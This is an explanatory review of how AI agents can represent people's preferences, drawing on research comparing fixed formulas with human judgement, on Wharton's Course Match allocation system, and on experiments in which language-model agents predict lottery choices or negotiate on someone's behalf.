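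An agent that judges each case separately still has these problems if it relies on records of its principal's past decisions. Suppose it handles a close case by copying a single earlier answer. If the principal gives their usual answer 86% of the time, and each answer is independent, the copied answer will match the next one only 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). An agent that knew the usual answer and always gave it would match the next one 86% of the time, and no agent could do better without knowing what makes the answer vary.

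A utility function fitted to many decisions is less sensitive to one odd answer, but it still keeps any bias that all the answers share. For example, an agent that learned only from the prices people put on bets would become very sure that they prefer long shots, even though their choices contradict this.

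## Studies comparing a fixed formula with case-by-case judgement

A formula fitted to someone's past judgements can be more accurate than the person who made them. Psychologists found this while studying how clinicians, admissions officers and other professionals make predictions. This finding is the best evidence for giving an agent a simple scoring rule.

Suppose someone rates hotels from their descriptions, giving two points for each location star and one for each comfort star. They also add three points when in a good mood and subtract three when in a bad one. Hotel P has four stars for location and three for comfort, so it should get 11 points. Hotel Q has three for location and four for comfort, so it should get 10. If they rate P in a bad mood and Q in a good one, P gets 8 and Q gets 13.

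Linear regression is a standard method for finding the weights that best reproduce a set of ratings. The person's moods are unrelated to the hotels, so their effects largely cancel out over many ratings and the weights come out close to two and one. A formula with those weights puts P ahead every time. But it loses anything sensible the person does that a weighted sum can't express, such as caring about comfort only on long stays. The formula is more accurate than the person only if removing the effects of mood helps more than losing those refinements hurts.

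### Clinicians and models of clinicians

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, tested this with ratings by 29 clinical psychologists. Each had read 861 psychiatric patients' results on a personality questionnaire, which gave 11 scores per patient, and rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, each patient seemed. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who collected the data, had chosen this task because clinicians believed they had to read the scores as a pattern, which should have put a weighted sum at a disadvantage.

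Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings without using the diagnoses, then compared both the ratings and the formula's predictions with the diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses (1 would be perfect), and the typical formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.31. The formula was more accurate than the psychologist it was based on for 25 of the 29 psychologists. Formulas built from only 86 patients were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons on the other 775 patients.

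An equation from earlier research shows where the difference comes from:

accuracy of the judge = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

accuracy of the formula = G·Rₑ

Here Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnosis, and G measures how closely the judge's formula agrees with that sum. Rₛ measures how well the judge's formula reproduces the judge's ratings. C is positive when the judge's departures from that formula tend to be right.

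For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The formula's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Inconsistency lowers the psychologist's accuracy by about 0.07 from that level, and well-judged departures from the formula raise it by only about 0.05.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better still. The average had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.33 for a formula fitted to it. Averaging cancels out much of the noise but keeps any good departures from the formula that the psychologists share. An agent could likewise judge the same case several times and average the results, although this would not correct an error it makes every time.

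### Why almost any sensible weights work

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes tested whether the formulas succeeded because they captured each judge's expertise. He compared the judges' weights with random ones. For each task, he and a colleague generated 10,000 random formulas, fixing only the direction of each weight, so that a higher test score always counted in an applicant's favour. They also tried putting all the items on a common scale and weighting them equally.

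| Prediction | Judges | Formula fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Formula fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

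The figures are correlations with the real outcome. The last column comes from testing each formula on cases not used to fit it. Random weights did about as well as or better than the judges' own weights, and equal weights beat both.

Different weights often produce similar scores. If X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8. Weights fitted to a small sample are also unreliable. Dawes says fitted weights need 15 or 20 observations per feature before they do better than equal weights on new cases. By that standard, an agent that tracked ten features of hotels would need 150 to 200 ratings from its principal.

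These results support simple formulas, but they also suggest that a fitted formula can succeed without finding a person's particular trade-offs, which hardly mattered in these tasks. Trade-offs matter much more when an agent chooses flights, because the cheaper ones tend to be slower. Suppose X is cheapness and Y is speed, both on a common scale, and r is the correlation between them. The correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y is (4 + 5r)/(5 + 4r), which is zero when r is −0.8. In that case, the scores given by someone who cares twice as much about price are uncorrelated with those given by someone who cares twice as much about speed. Dawes notes that different weightings generally give similar scores as long as the items are not negatively correlated.

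A weighted sum can predict value well even when the features interact. In one experiment, people learned to estimate the value of ellipses, which was calculated by multiplying pairs of features (size, shape and shade) and adding the products. An equally weighted sum of the features had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values, against 0.84 for the people's estimates, even though they saw the right answer after every attempt. The sum worked because a higher score on any feature always raised the value. This isn't the case for a principal who wants a lively hotel on holiday and a quiet one for work.

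People still need to decide what goes into the formula. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features the doctors had coded did. In an agent, a language model could likewise read hotel reviews and score each hotel for noise, and a formula could combine that score with the price.

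The comparison also depends on how the information is measured. In a study of 43 bank loan officers predicting which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, the officers were right 74% of the time on average and their formulas 72%. Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling some heavily skewed financial ratios, and 72% of the formulas were then more accurate than their officers. Dawes adds that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

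### The size of the advantage

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Statistical methods were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average, and substantially more accurate in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Some of these methods were formulas fitted directly to outcomes, an advantage an agent usually lacks because it rarely has a record of which past decisions served its principal.

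Formulas that model a judge's own judgements are a closer comparison. Karelaia and Hogarth's working paper *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007) covers 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, and the estimated accuracy of their formulas was 0.64. The formulas had less of an advantage when the judges were experienced, had a chance to learn the task or had to find the relevant information themselves. The published version (2008) covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.

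In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) found a smaller gain from replacing judges with a formula when they excluded studies that gave judges feedback and included only realistic tasks. Across 35 studies and 52 tasks, the formula raised the correlation by 0.07 on average and did better than the judge in 42 tasks. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, although they did not consider this clear evidence that expertise matters. If a principal counts as an expert on their own wishes, an agent's designer should expect the 0.03 gain.

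### Predicting facts and serving aims

Most of these studies score predictions against an external fact, such as a diagnosis or a bankruptcy. Kaufmann and Wittmann found that formulas gave a gain of 0.08 on the 33 tasks with an objective standard and 0.03 on the four with a subjective one. The confidence interval for the subjective tasks, −0.19 to 0.25, is too wide to show whether formulas help on them. Even those four tasks measured agreement with someone else, such as another physician.

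Of the prediction tasks in Dawes's table, predicting faculty ratings most resembles an agent's work, because an admissions committee chooses students on behalf of a department whose members later rate them. An equal-weight formula predicted those ratings better than the committee did, with a correlation of 0.48 against 0.19. But the committee's correlation is based on only 23 students, and the faculty could not rate applicants the committee had rejected.

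A formula can beat a principal only by a standard other than the principal's own verdict that day, such as the verdict they would give in a neutral mood or the one they would endorse later. By that standard, the formula's value depends largely on C, which measures whether the principal's departures from the formula are right. With Karelaia and Hogarth's average values (G = 0.81, Rₑ = 0.79, Rₛ = 0.80), the principal would do better than the formula if C were above about 0.35. The average C in their data was only 0.05, and it was 0.17 for experts. C could be much higher for people judging their own aims, since they know things about their week that the agent never learns.

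One of Dawes's examples compares people's own assessments of their marriages with a formula, the rate at which a couple makes love minus the rate at which they argue. Of 30 couples who reported being happy, 28 made love more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they made love. In two later samples, the formula's correlation with self-rated happiness was 0.40 and 0.81. The higher figure may be inflated because those people rated their marriages after keeping count, and one decided to divorce on seeing the totals. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, therefore advises asking about the relationship first. An agent that shows its principal a score before asking for a judgement could influence the answer in the same way.

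A formula can also combine aims directly. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to adopt a hollow-point bullet, and civil liberties groups objected that it caused worse injuries. Two researchers asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, then had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so the researchers weighted the three equally. The top-scoring bullet had more stopping power than the one then in use and was less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it.

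The success came mostly from separating the questions. Dawes points out that all but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other bullet, and any weighting would have picked one of those eight. Equal weighting also involved a hidden value judgement. The two kinds of risk were almost perfectly correlated, so counting them separately gave harm about twice the weight of stopping power. An agent that scores hotels equally on "quiet", "peaceful" and "cheap" would make the same mistake, because it would count quietness twice.

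### The decisive fact that a formula omits

In Meehl's well-known example, a professor's habits make a trip to the cinema very likely, but the professor has just broken a leg. A formula based on habits predicts the trip, and anyone who knows about the leg can see that the prediction is wrong. An agent using a formula might likewise choose the best-located hotel because the formula leaves out that the hotel's lift is out of order and the principal is on crutches.

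Letting the agent override the formula solves this only if the agent rarely overrides it. Suppose the formula picks the right hotel on 90% of ordinary trips but always fails on the one trip in 100 with a decisive fact. Over 1,000 trips, an agent that overrides the formula on exactly those ten trips, and chooses well, gets ten more right. If the agent also overrides it on 90 ordinary trips and is right on 60% of them, it gets 54 of those right, while the formula would have got 81. Overall, the agent then gets 17 fewer trips right than if it had always followed the formula.

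People tend to remember the cases a formula gets wrong. Dawes knew of no clinician who had done better than Goldberg's earlier formula for distinguishing psychosis from neurosis. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor nevertheless stopped using it because it made "obvious errors". An obvious error is a good reason to look for a feature missing from the formula, but the hospital also needed to count the less obvious errors its clinicians would make instead.

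### Formulas and exceptions that people recognise as their own

In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues let people build formulas to represent them in deciding who receives each donation from a service that transports donated food. The service has to balance equity against efficiency. Participants compared a model learned from their choices between pairs of options with a rule they had written themselves. The models then voted on their behalf.

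Participants in *WeBuildAI* felt confident that their models represented their beliefs, and the process also exposed inconsistencies in how people made decisions. This is evidence about whether people endorse the models, which most studies of clinicians didn't measure. But confidence in a model doesn't show that it will make the right choice in a new case. The models' votes also produced a policy for a community, so a participant could be outvoted even if their model represented them well.

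In *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) studied exceptions to rules. They started from the problem that a fixed rule can be both too strict and too lenient. For example, a ban on vehicles in a park, read literally, keeps out ambulances but may let in drones. In their experiment, people judged when it was acceptable to cut in line.

The model by Awad and colleagues builds on conditional preference networks, which store statements such as "I prefer red wine to white wine if meat is served". This statement compares two meals that differ only in the wine, and it needs no numbers. The model adds a step in which the person evaluates the situation before deciding whether a rule applies. The person can consider the consequences of breaking the rule and what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. For example, if every bakery customer who needed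 only a napkin went straight to the counter, the line would hardly slow down, but if everyone who wanted bread did so, there would be no line left.

The model predicted participants' judgements better than most standard machine learning methods, including XGBoost and support vector machines. This result supports giving an agent an explicit account of why a rule has exceptions, instead of expecting it to infer them from examples alone. The model is itself a formal rule that takes context as an input, so the result does not favour unaided judgement over formulas. The model also predicts what people find acceptable in general, but an agent standing in line for someone has to account for whether that person would be embarrassed to push in.

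## Course schedules chosen from reported values

In 2013 the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School began using a computer system called Course Match to choose its MBA students' courses based on values the students report. Students can't rank every possible schedule themselves, because one term's courses may form hundreds of millions of schedules. Budish and Kessler (2016), in *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, tested the system before Wharton adopted it. They showed students two schedules side by side and checked whether the students picked the one the system ranked higher.

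### How the system picks a schedule

Each student gives their favourite course a value of 100 and any other course they might take a value from 1 to 100. They can also enter an adjustment, positive or negative, for taking two particular courses together. A schedule's score is the sum of its values and adjustments. Every student gets a budget of 5,000 points, plus a small random amount to break ties, and the computer searches for prices at which demand for each course roughly matches the number of seats. It then buys each student the highest-scoring schedule they can afford. Students in the experiment were told in their instructions that the computer "acts as your agent".

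Suppose a student needs only two courses and values corporate valuation at 100, venture capital at 80 and negotiation at 60. The first two overlap, so the student enters an adjustment of −50 for taking both. The courses' prices are 2,800, 2,000 and 1,500 points, respectively.

| Schedule | Score | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation and venture capital | 100 + 80 − 50 = 130 | 4,800 |
| Valuation and negotiation | 100 + 60 = 160 | 4,300 |
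| Venture capital and negotiation | 80 + 60 = 140 | 3,500 |

The computer buys valuation and negotiation. Without the adjustment, it would have bought valuation and venture capital, with a score of 180.

If negotiation cost 2,500 points, the student could no longer afford both negotiation and valuation, so the computer would buy venture capital and negotiation. But if the student had entered −30 instead of −50, valuation and venture capital would score 150, and the computer would buy those instead. The student therefore has to get both the direction and the size of the adjustment right.

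This is a scalar utility function in which the value of a course can depend on only one other course at a time. So a student who wants at most one of five similar courses has to enter ten separate adjustments, and a student who wants at least one class every day cannot enter that preference.

### The experiment

Budish and Kessler recruited 132 Wharton MBA students for eight sessions in late 2011. The students chose five courses from 25 real course sections for the coming term, imagining it was their last. Experiments on systems like this usually assign participants artificial preferences and pay them for satisfying those preferences, which would not have shown whether students could put their own preferences into numbers.

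Each student used both the new system and a shortened version of Wharton's existing auction, in which students bid points for courses themselves. They had ten minutes to enter their values in the new system and could check them against the ten schedules that the computer scored highest.

The students then answered up to 19 questions about which of two whole schedules they preferred and how strongly. The first and last questions both compared the schedules they had received from the two systems. The others involved schedules that other students had received, or that the student would have received with a larger or smaller budget.

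None of these choices affected anyone's real courses, and the only payment was two $250 prizes drawn at random in each session. Budish and Kessler argue that careless answers would make the reported values look less accurate than they were, and would hide some of the new system's advantage. This is reasonable, but the lack of incentives might also explain why students entered so little. On average, they gave values to about 12 of the 25 courses and made 1.08 adjustments, out of 300 possible pairs. The median number of adjustments was zero, so for at least half the students the score was a plain sum of course values. These students may not have cared much about combinations, or they may have found adjustments too much trouble to enter in ten minutes.

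### Where the scores and the students disagreed

The reported values agreed with the direct comparisons in 84.41% of 1,661 cases and in 92.11% of the cases where the student expressed a strong preference.

| Student's stated preference | Comparisons | Reported values disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 735 | 8% |
| Moderate | 665 | 17% |
| Slight | 261 | 33% |
| All | 1,661 | 16% |

Most disagreements were small. The median difference in score was 38 points, a little over a third of the value of a favourite course. But about three-quarters of the students had at least one disagreement.

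Students had particular trouble reporting how much more they valued one course than another. Some comparisons between schedules depend only on the order of the courses. For example, a schedule with a student's first, third, fifth, seventh and ninth choices always scores higher than one with the second, fourth, sixth, eighth and tenth. But if one schedule has the first, second, eighth, ninth and tenth choices and the other has the third to the seventh, the result depends on how much more the student values the top two. Disagreements were 21 percentage points more common in the 369 comparisons that depended on the size of the values. The scores in these comparisons also tend to be closer, but the gap was still 15 points after Budish and Kessler controlled for the difference in score. An agent faces the same difficulty whenever it has to weigh one large advantage against several small ones.

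The formula also left out features that students may have cared about. Wharton staff suggested two such features, a class every day from Monday to Thursday and no long gaps between classes. Disagreements were 6 percentage points more common when the lower-scoring schedule had one of these features and the other lacked it. This is weak evidence, since the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

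### Which system gave students better schedules

Seventeen students received the same schedule from both systems. Of the other 115, 56 preferred the new system's schedule both times they were asked, 42 preferred the auction's both times, and 17 changed their answer. If neither system were better, the new one would still lead by at least this much about 9% of the time. The new system did better on fairness. Forty students envied fewer of their classmates' schedules under the new system, and 23 envied fewer under the auction.

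The new system's advantage was much larger when measured by the reported values. It gave 79 students the higher-scoring schedule, and the auction gave 35 students theirs. Budish and Kessler conclude that reporting mistakes considerably reduced the new system's benefits, and they treat the 79 to 35 result as an upper bound on what accurate reporting could achieve.

The new system looks for the schedule with the highest reported score, so it tends to pick courses that students overvalued by mistake. Suppose two courses are each worth 60 to a student, who reports 70 for one and 50 for the other. If they cost the same, the system buys the first and records a gain of 20 points that the student never receives. The auction did not use the reported values, so errors in them don't favour its schedules in this way. Similarly, any agent that judges its choices by the scores it used to make them will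 overstate its success.

### How reliable the direct comparisons were

Budish and Kessler treat the direct comparisons as the students' true preferences. But of the 115 students who compared their two schedules twice, 17 (14.8%) gave a different answer the second time. So where direct comparisons disagreed with the reported values (15.59% of comparisons), some of the mistakes may be in the comparisons rather than in the reported values.

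A simple model gives a rough idea of how many. Suppose every student has a true preference and each direct answer is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. A student reverses if exactly one of the two answers is wrong, so

2e(1 − e) = 17/115

which gives an e of about 8%. Now let r be the share of comparisons that the reported values rank wrongly. A disagreement occurs when either the reported values or the direct answer is wrong, but not both:

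r(1 − e) + (1 − r)e = 0.1559

This gives an r of about 9%, so on these assumptions the reported values were right about 91% of the time. Nearly half of the 259 disagreements were mistakes in the students' direct comparisons. Even perfectly reported values would have disagreed with those comparisons 8% of the time.

This estimate is very uncertain, partly because it comes from only 17 reversals. The 95% confidence interval for the reversal rate is about 9% to 22%, which would put r between about 4% and 12%.

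The repeated question may also have been easier or harder than the others. Some pairs of schedules differed greatly in score and others hardly at all, so a single error rate is unlikely to fit them all. The schedules swapped sides between the first and last questions, so a habit of choosing the one on the left would look like a reversal. On the other hand, a student who remembered their first answer might have repeated it without thinking. A student might also have chosen wrongly both times by overlooking the same early class, and the model would not capture that error.

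Students also could not answer that they were indifferent or unable to choose. If all 17 reversals came from students with no preference who answered at random, about 17 more such students would have given the same answer twice by chance. That would leave only about 81 of the 115 with a real preference between their two schedules. The rest would have had no preference for their reported values or direct comparison to match, so neither could be wrong.

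The strength ratings support a mixture of these explanations. Of the 17 students, three preferred the new system's schedule more strongly, five preferred the auction's more strongly, and nine had preferences that were equally strong both times. Counting the first eight by their stronger answer changes the result from 56–42 to 59–47.

### What happened after Wharton adopted it

Wharton's annual survey asked students about the auction in its last year and about Course Match in its first. The share who were satisfied with their schedule rose from 45% to 64%. The share who thought the system allocated courses fairly rose from 28% to 65%, and the share who rated it effective or very effective rose from 24% to 53%. (Budish later became a director of Cognomos, the company that now owns the software, and has a stake in it.)

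These are large improvements, but they don't show how well the scores represented what students wanted. Course Match also gave students nearly equal budgets, and the share who got none of the 20 most popular courses fell from 32% to 13%. Students might have been happier with this distribution even if the scores were only roughly right. Wharton had also made changes since the experiment, training students to think about the size of their values, letting them look further down the computer's ranking of schedules and showing them the final prices. In the experiment, students had no clear overall preference between the two systems.

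### Correcting the values with a few questions

Students find it easier to compare whole schedules than to put values on courses, so a system could use comparisons to correct the values. *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022) presents a version of Course Match that does this. Students enter their values as before, and the system uses them to train a separate neural network for each student, which predicts how much that student would like any schedule. The system then shows the student pairs of schedules that they can probably afford and are predicted to like, and asks which schedule in each pair they prefer. It retrains the network on the answers and uses it to choose the final schedule.

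Soumalias and colleagues illustrate the method with a student who can take two of four courses and can afford any pair except courses 1 and 2. For simplicity, the example uses a plain sum instead of a neural network.

| | Course 1 | Course 2 | Course 3 | Course 4 | Schedule chosen | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 85 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 1 and 3 | 135 |
| Reported values | 75 | 77 | 42 | 45 | 2 and 4 | 110 |
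| After one question | 80 | 72 | 42 | 45 | 1 and 4 | 125 |
| After two questions | 80 | 72 | 47 | 40 | 1 and 3 | 135 |

The student's first answer shows that they prefer courses 1 and 4 to courses 2 and 4, so the system raises its value for course 1 and lowers its value for course 2. The second answer shows that they prefer courses 1 and 3 to courses 1 and 4. Three of the four values are still wrong, but the system chooses the best schedule.

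Soumalias and colleagues tested the method on simulated students, whose reporting mistakes they tuned to match those in the Wharton experiment. The table gives results for 100 students and 25 courses, as a percentage of the average value that students would get if the system knew their preferences exactly.

| Information used | Average student | Worst-off student |
|---|---|---|
| Reported values only | 79.3 | 41.5 |
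| With 1 question | 80.1 | 42.6 |
| With 10 questions | 87.6 | 52.2 |
| With 20 questions | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| Reported values without mistakes | 98.8 | 72.7 |

The choice of questions was important. Ten questions about randomly chosen affordable schedules raised the average only to 79.9.

The last row of the table suggests that a sum with pairwise adjustments would be almost good enough if people could fill it in correctly. But this result depends on how Soumalias and colleagues simulated students' preferences, and real students may care about more complicated combinations.

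The simulated gains also depend on how accurate the direct comparisons in the Wharton experiment were. The simulation counts every disagreement between a student's reported values and direct comparisons as a reporting mistake. If nearly half of these disagreements came from mistakes in the comparisons instead, the simulated students misreport too often, and the questions have more mistakes to correct than they would in practice. Soumalias and colleagues also simulated students who made about half as many reporting mistakes, and the questions still helped. In the main simulation, ten questions raised the average student's value by 10.5% when students answered them all correctly, and by 6.2% when they got 16% of them wrong. The method looks useful even with unreliable answers, though it still needs a trial with real students.

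### Having a language model answer the questions

Students may not want to answer twenty questions about schedules. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a language model answer for them. The student enters values as before and also writes one description of what they want, such as courses close together in the week or only one of two similar courses. The language model uses the description to answer roughly 300 comparison questions, and the system uses those answers to correct the values.

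In simulations, this raised the value of students' schedules by 19.3% compared with schedules chosen from the reported values alone. Having students answer twenty questions themselves raised it by 14.2%. The language model was right only about 72% of the time, but it answered many more questions, and the training method allowed for errors. Schedules improved in 74% of the simulations and got worse in the other 26%.

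The gains depend heavily on the accuracy of the answers. When the language model did not first go through each schedule's courses and how they fitted together, its accuracy fell to about 60% and the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Soumalias and colleagues also replaced the language model with simulated answers that contained random errors. Answers that were 70% accurate raised the value by 26.5%, 60% accuracy raised it by 4.3%, and 55% lowered it by 14%. The real language model raised the value less than simulated answers of the same accuracy, perhaps because it repeatedly misread a student's description in the same way, and such errors don't cancel out.

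The students were simulated, and a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote each description from a student's exact preferences, including which courses went well together. A real student might forget to mention much of this. Every course had unlimited seats, so the system never had to choose among a student's less favoured schedules. In a pilot, a stronger model, o1, answered more than 80% of the comparisons correctly, but Soumalias and colleagues stopped the pilot because of its cost.

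The language model was less accurate when a comparison depended on numerical trade-offs, which the Wharton students also found hardest. A better model might not solve this, because the descriptions deliberately left out exact numbers. If a student writes that they strongly prefer morning classes, that doesn't establish whether they would give up their favourite course for a morning class.

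## Experiments in which an AI agent chooses for a person

In the lottery experiment described earlier, Ellis and Huang compared an agent that learns from a person's past choices with one that follows the person's written instructions. The participants were 267 American adults.

### Past choices and written instructions

Each person started with 13 pairs of lotteries. Two pairs were easy because one lottery paid far more on average or was at least as good in every respect. Five were hard, with smaller differences in average payment and usually more possible prizes. The other six tested for violations of the independence axiom, such as the common-ratio effect.

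People then spent at least a minute writing general instructions and could look back at their 13 choices as they wrote. Afterwards they chose from 13 new pairs, and Ellis and Huang did not tell them that the agents would have to predict these choices. The bonus came from a lottery that either an agent or the person had picked, so people had a financial reason to write useful instructions and choose honestly.

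Both agents ran on the language model Claude Opus 4.5. The choice agent received the person's first 13 choices, and the instruction agent received only what the person had written. Ellis and Huang also tried an agent that had no information about the person, an agent given instructions that an AI wrote from the 13 choices, and a conventional utility function.

| Information used to predict the new choices | Match rate |
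|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |
| A utility function fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The choice agent's lead of three percentage points over the instruction agent is statistically reliable but small, equal to less than half a question out of the 13 each person answered. The agent given no information about the person already predicted about 8.5 of the 13 choices, because many people make the same choices.

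Even without instructions, the choice agent did as well as the instruction agent when given only two hard choices, or two of the choices that test independence. Two easy choices raised its match rate only to 68%, presumably because nearly everyone answers the easy questions the same way.

The AI-written instructions show that text can convey most of what the choices reveal. The AI and the people worked from the same 13 choices, but the AI wrote 1,546 characters on average, while people wrote 239. People used words like "highest" and "chance" about five times as often as the AI, which used "expected" and "value" about seven times as often as people. An agent could therefore draft instructions from someone's past choices and let them correct the draft, although Ellis and Huang did not test this.

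### A utility function with one number for risk

The utility function in the table assumes constant relative risk aversion, a standard form in economics:

u(x) = x^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ)

Here x is an amount of money and ρ measures the person's caution. A person with ρ = 0 cares only about the average payment, and a higher ρ makes large prizes count for less. Ellis and Huang estimated each person's ρ from their first 13 choices. They also allowed for mistakes, which they assumed are more likely when two lotteries have similar expected utilities.

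Suppose someone can have $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $40. With ρ = 0.5, utility is proportional to the square root of the payment, so the certain $30 scores 5.48 and the gamble scores 0.8 × 6.32, or 5.06. The model therefore predicts that this person takes the $30. If both probabilities are divided by four, to 25% and 20%, the scores become 1.37 and 1.26. The model still predicts that they choose the $30 lottery, but gives that choice a lower probability. Under the model, anyone with ρ above about 0.22 should prefer the $30 lottery in both questions, so a switch to the $40 lottery can only be a mistake.

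The utility function and the choice agent matched people's choices at statistically indistinguishable rates, and they made the same prediction 80% of the time. Each question had only two answers, so exactly one of them was right whenever they disagreed. The published rates imply that they were right about 81% of the time when they agreed, and that each was right about half the time when they disagreed. An agent could ask the person whenever the two predictions differ, which would raise the match rate to roughly 85% if people's answers matched the choices they would have made.

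Money lotteries are close to an ideal setting for a scalar utility function. Every outcome is an amount of money, the probabilities are shown on the screen, and a person's reasons for wanting $30 are unlikely to change between one question and the next. A choice of hotel has none of these advantages. Even with lotteries, the utility function only matched a language model that had read the same 13 choices.

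The match rates don't show how close either method came to the best possible result. No question was repeated exactly, so how often people would have contradicted themselves is unknown. If they did so as often as the Wharton students who compared the same two schedules twice, even a perfect agent would have failed to match some of their choices.

### People whose choices violate independence

Ellis and Huang counted how often each person's first choices showed a common-ratio effect, the related common-consequence effect that Allais described, or the reverse of either. The count could run from zero to four. A quarter of the people scored zero and 23% scored three or four.

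For people with no such reversals, the two agents had similar match rates, 77% for the instruction agent and 78% for the choice agent. Each reversal lowered the instruction agent's rate by 4.1 percentage points and the choice agent's by 2.6. For someone with all four reversals, the estimated rates are about 61% and 68%, respectively.

Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which they can act on but find hard to describe. Someone whose choices fit expected utility theory only has to convey how cautious they are, but others might also give extra weight to certainty or to small chances without knowing it.

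Random choice could explain some of the pattern, but pure randomness would not explain why the gap between the two agents widened. A person who picked lotteries by tossing a coin would show two reversals out of four on average and would be hard for any agent to predict. Both agents' accuracy would then move towards 50%, and the gap between them would shrink.

Ellis and Huang also fitted cumulative prospect theory, which is more flexible and allows for the Allais paradox, but got similar results to those from the simpler function. Thirteen choices per person may have been too few to estimate the extra parameters well.

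### Choosing which agent to trust

The choice agent was more accurate for 46% of people, the instruction agent was more accurate for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Before seeing any results, people chose which agent would act for them. Leaving out the ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than guessing. Most of them (82%) picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so their choices were usually sensible given their expectations, but those expectations were often wrong.

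An agent often has both kinds of information and must decide which to follow. The two Claude agents disagreed on 25% of the questions. Their three-point difference in match rates implies that the choice agent was right in about 56% of these disagreements. Yet when Ellis and Huang gave Claude both the choices and the instructions, it followed the instructions 67% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which produced similar results overall, did so 49% of the time.

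Claude would have predicted people's choices more accurately if it had relied less on the instructions, though a person might want it to rely on them that much. Someone who writes "never risk getting nothing" and then takes a gamble may regard the gamble as a lapse, but following the written rule would still lower the agent's match rate.

### Different instructions for the same goal

People's instructions can produce different results even when everyone wants the same thing. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for AI agents that would negotiate over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so at a price of $20,000 each side would gain $2,000. Everyone wrote instructions for both roles and could run practice negotiations before submitting them. Each person's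 bonus depended on their average gain across the two roles.

The agents' results varied at least as much as those of people who negotiated directly. The text of the instructions accounted for 63% of the variation, and measured characteristics of the writers, such as personality and gender, accounted for about 17%. In *Agentic Interactions*, a summary of a talk by Imas, Bronevetsky (2026) reports that 73% of the variation depended on who wrote the instructions, and that the gender gap between negotiators reversed when they used AI agents. Imas and colleagues call the skill of getting an agent to serve one's goal "machine fluency".

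The experiment gave every participant a scalar objective in dollars, so differences in taste can't explain the results. Participants still had to choose a strategy for pursuing that objective, including when to make concessions, and their strategies differed. Imas and colleagues asked them for a "strategic playbook" that would work in many situations, which probably made their strategies more varied. An agent that only picks from a fixed menu would leave much less room for variety.

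Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference to the outcomes, but Anthropic got a different result in Project Deal, a test in which agents traded on behalf of its employees. The stronger Opus model earned $2.68 more per sale than the smaller Haiku model and paid $2.45 less per purchase, according to the trade publication Practical Ecommerce. People with the same aims may therefore get different results depending on which model they use, as well as how they instruct it.

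### Agents that ask before they act

When people struggle to write instructions, an agent can help by asking them questions. Li, Tamkin and colleagues developed an early version of this method in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2025, first released in 2023). A language model questions a person for five minutes, and a language model then uses the transcript to predict the person's judgements in new cases.

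In one illustration, a person writes that they like articles about science and dislike articles about finance. When asked about hobbies, they mention that they play tennis and read a lot about it. An agent relying only on the written description would never have recommended an article about a tennis match.

Li and colleagues tested three types of question: examples for the person to label, yes-or-no questions and open-ended questions. In three tasks, the model had to predict which of 16 articles a person would like, in which of 28 situations they would think it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses they would consider valid. The model predicted people's judgements about the articles and the email addresses better from their replies to open-ended questions than from their written instructions, and about equally well for the stolen bread. People also found answering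 questions less work than writing instructions or labelling examples, and said that the questions raised points they hadn't thought of. In the 2023 version of the paper, the researchers concluded more cautiously that the method was "(sometimes)" more accurate.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), an agent keeps track of what it believes about the user and uses those beliefs to choose which question to ask. It can store the beliefs as a list of complete profiles or a list of separate preferences, with a probability for each entry.

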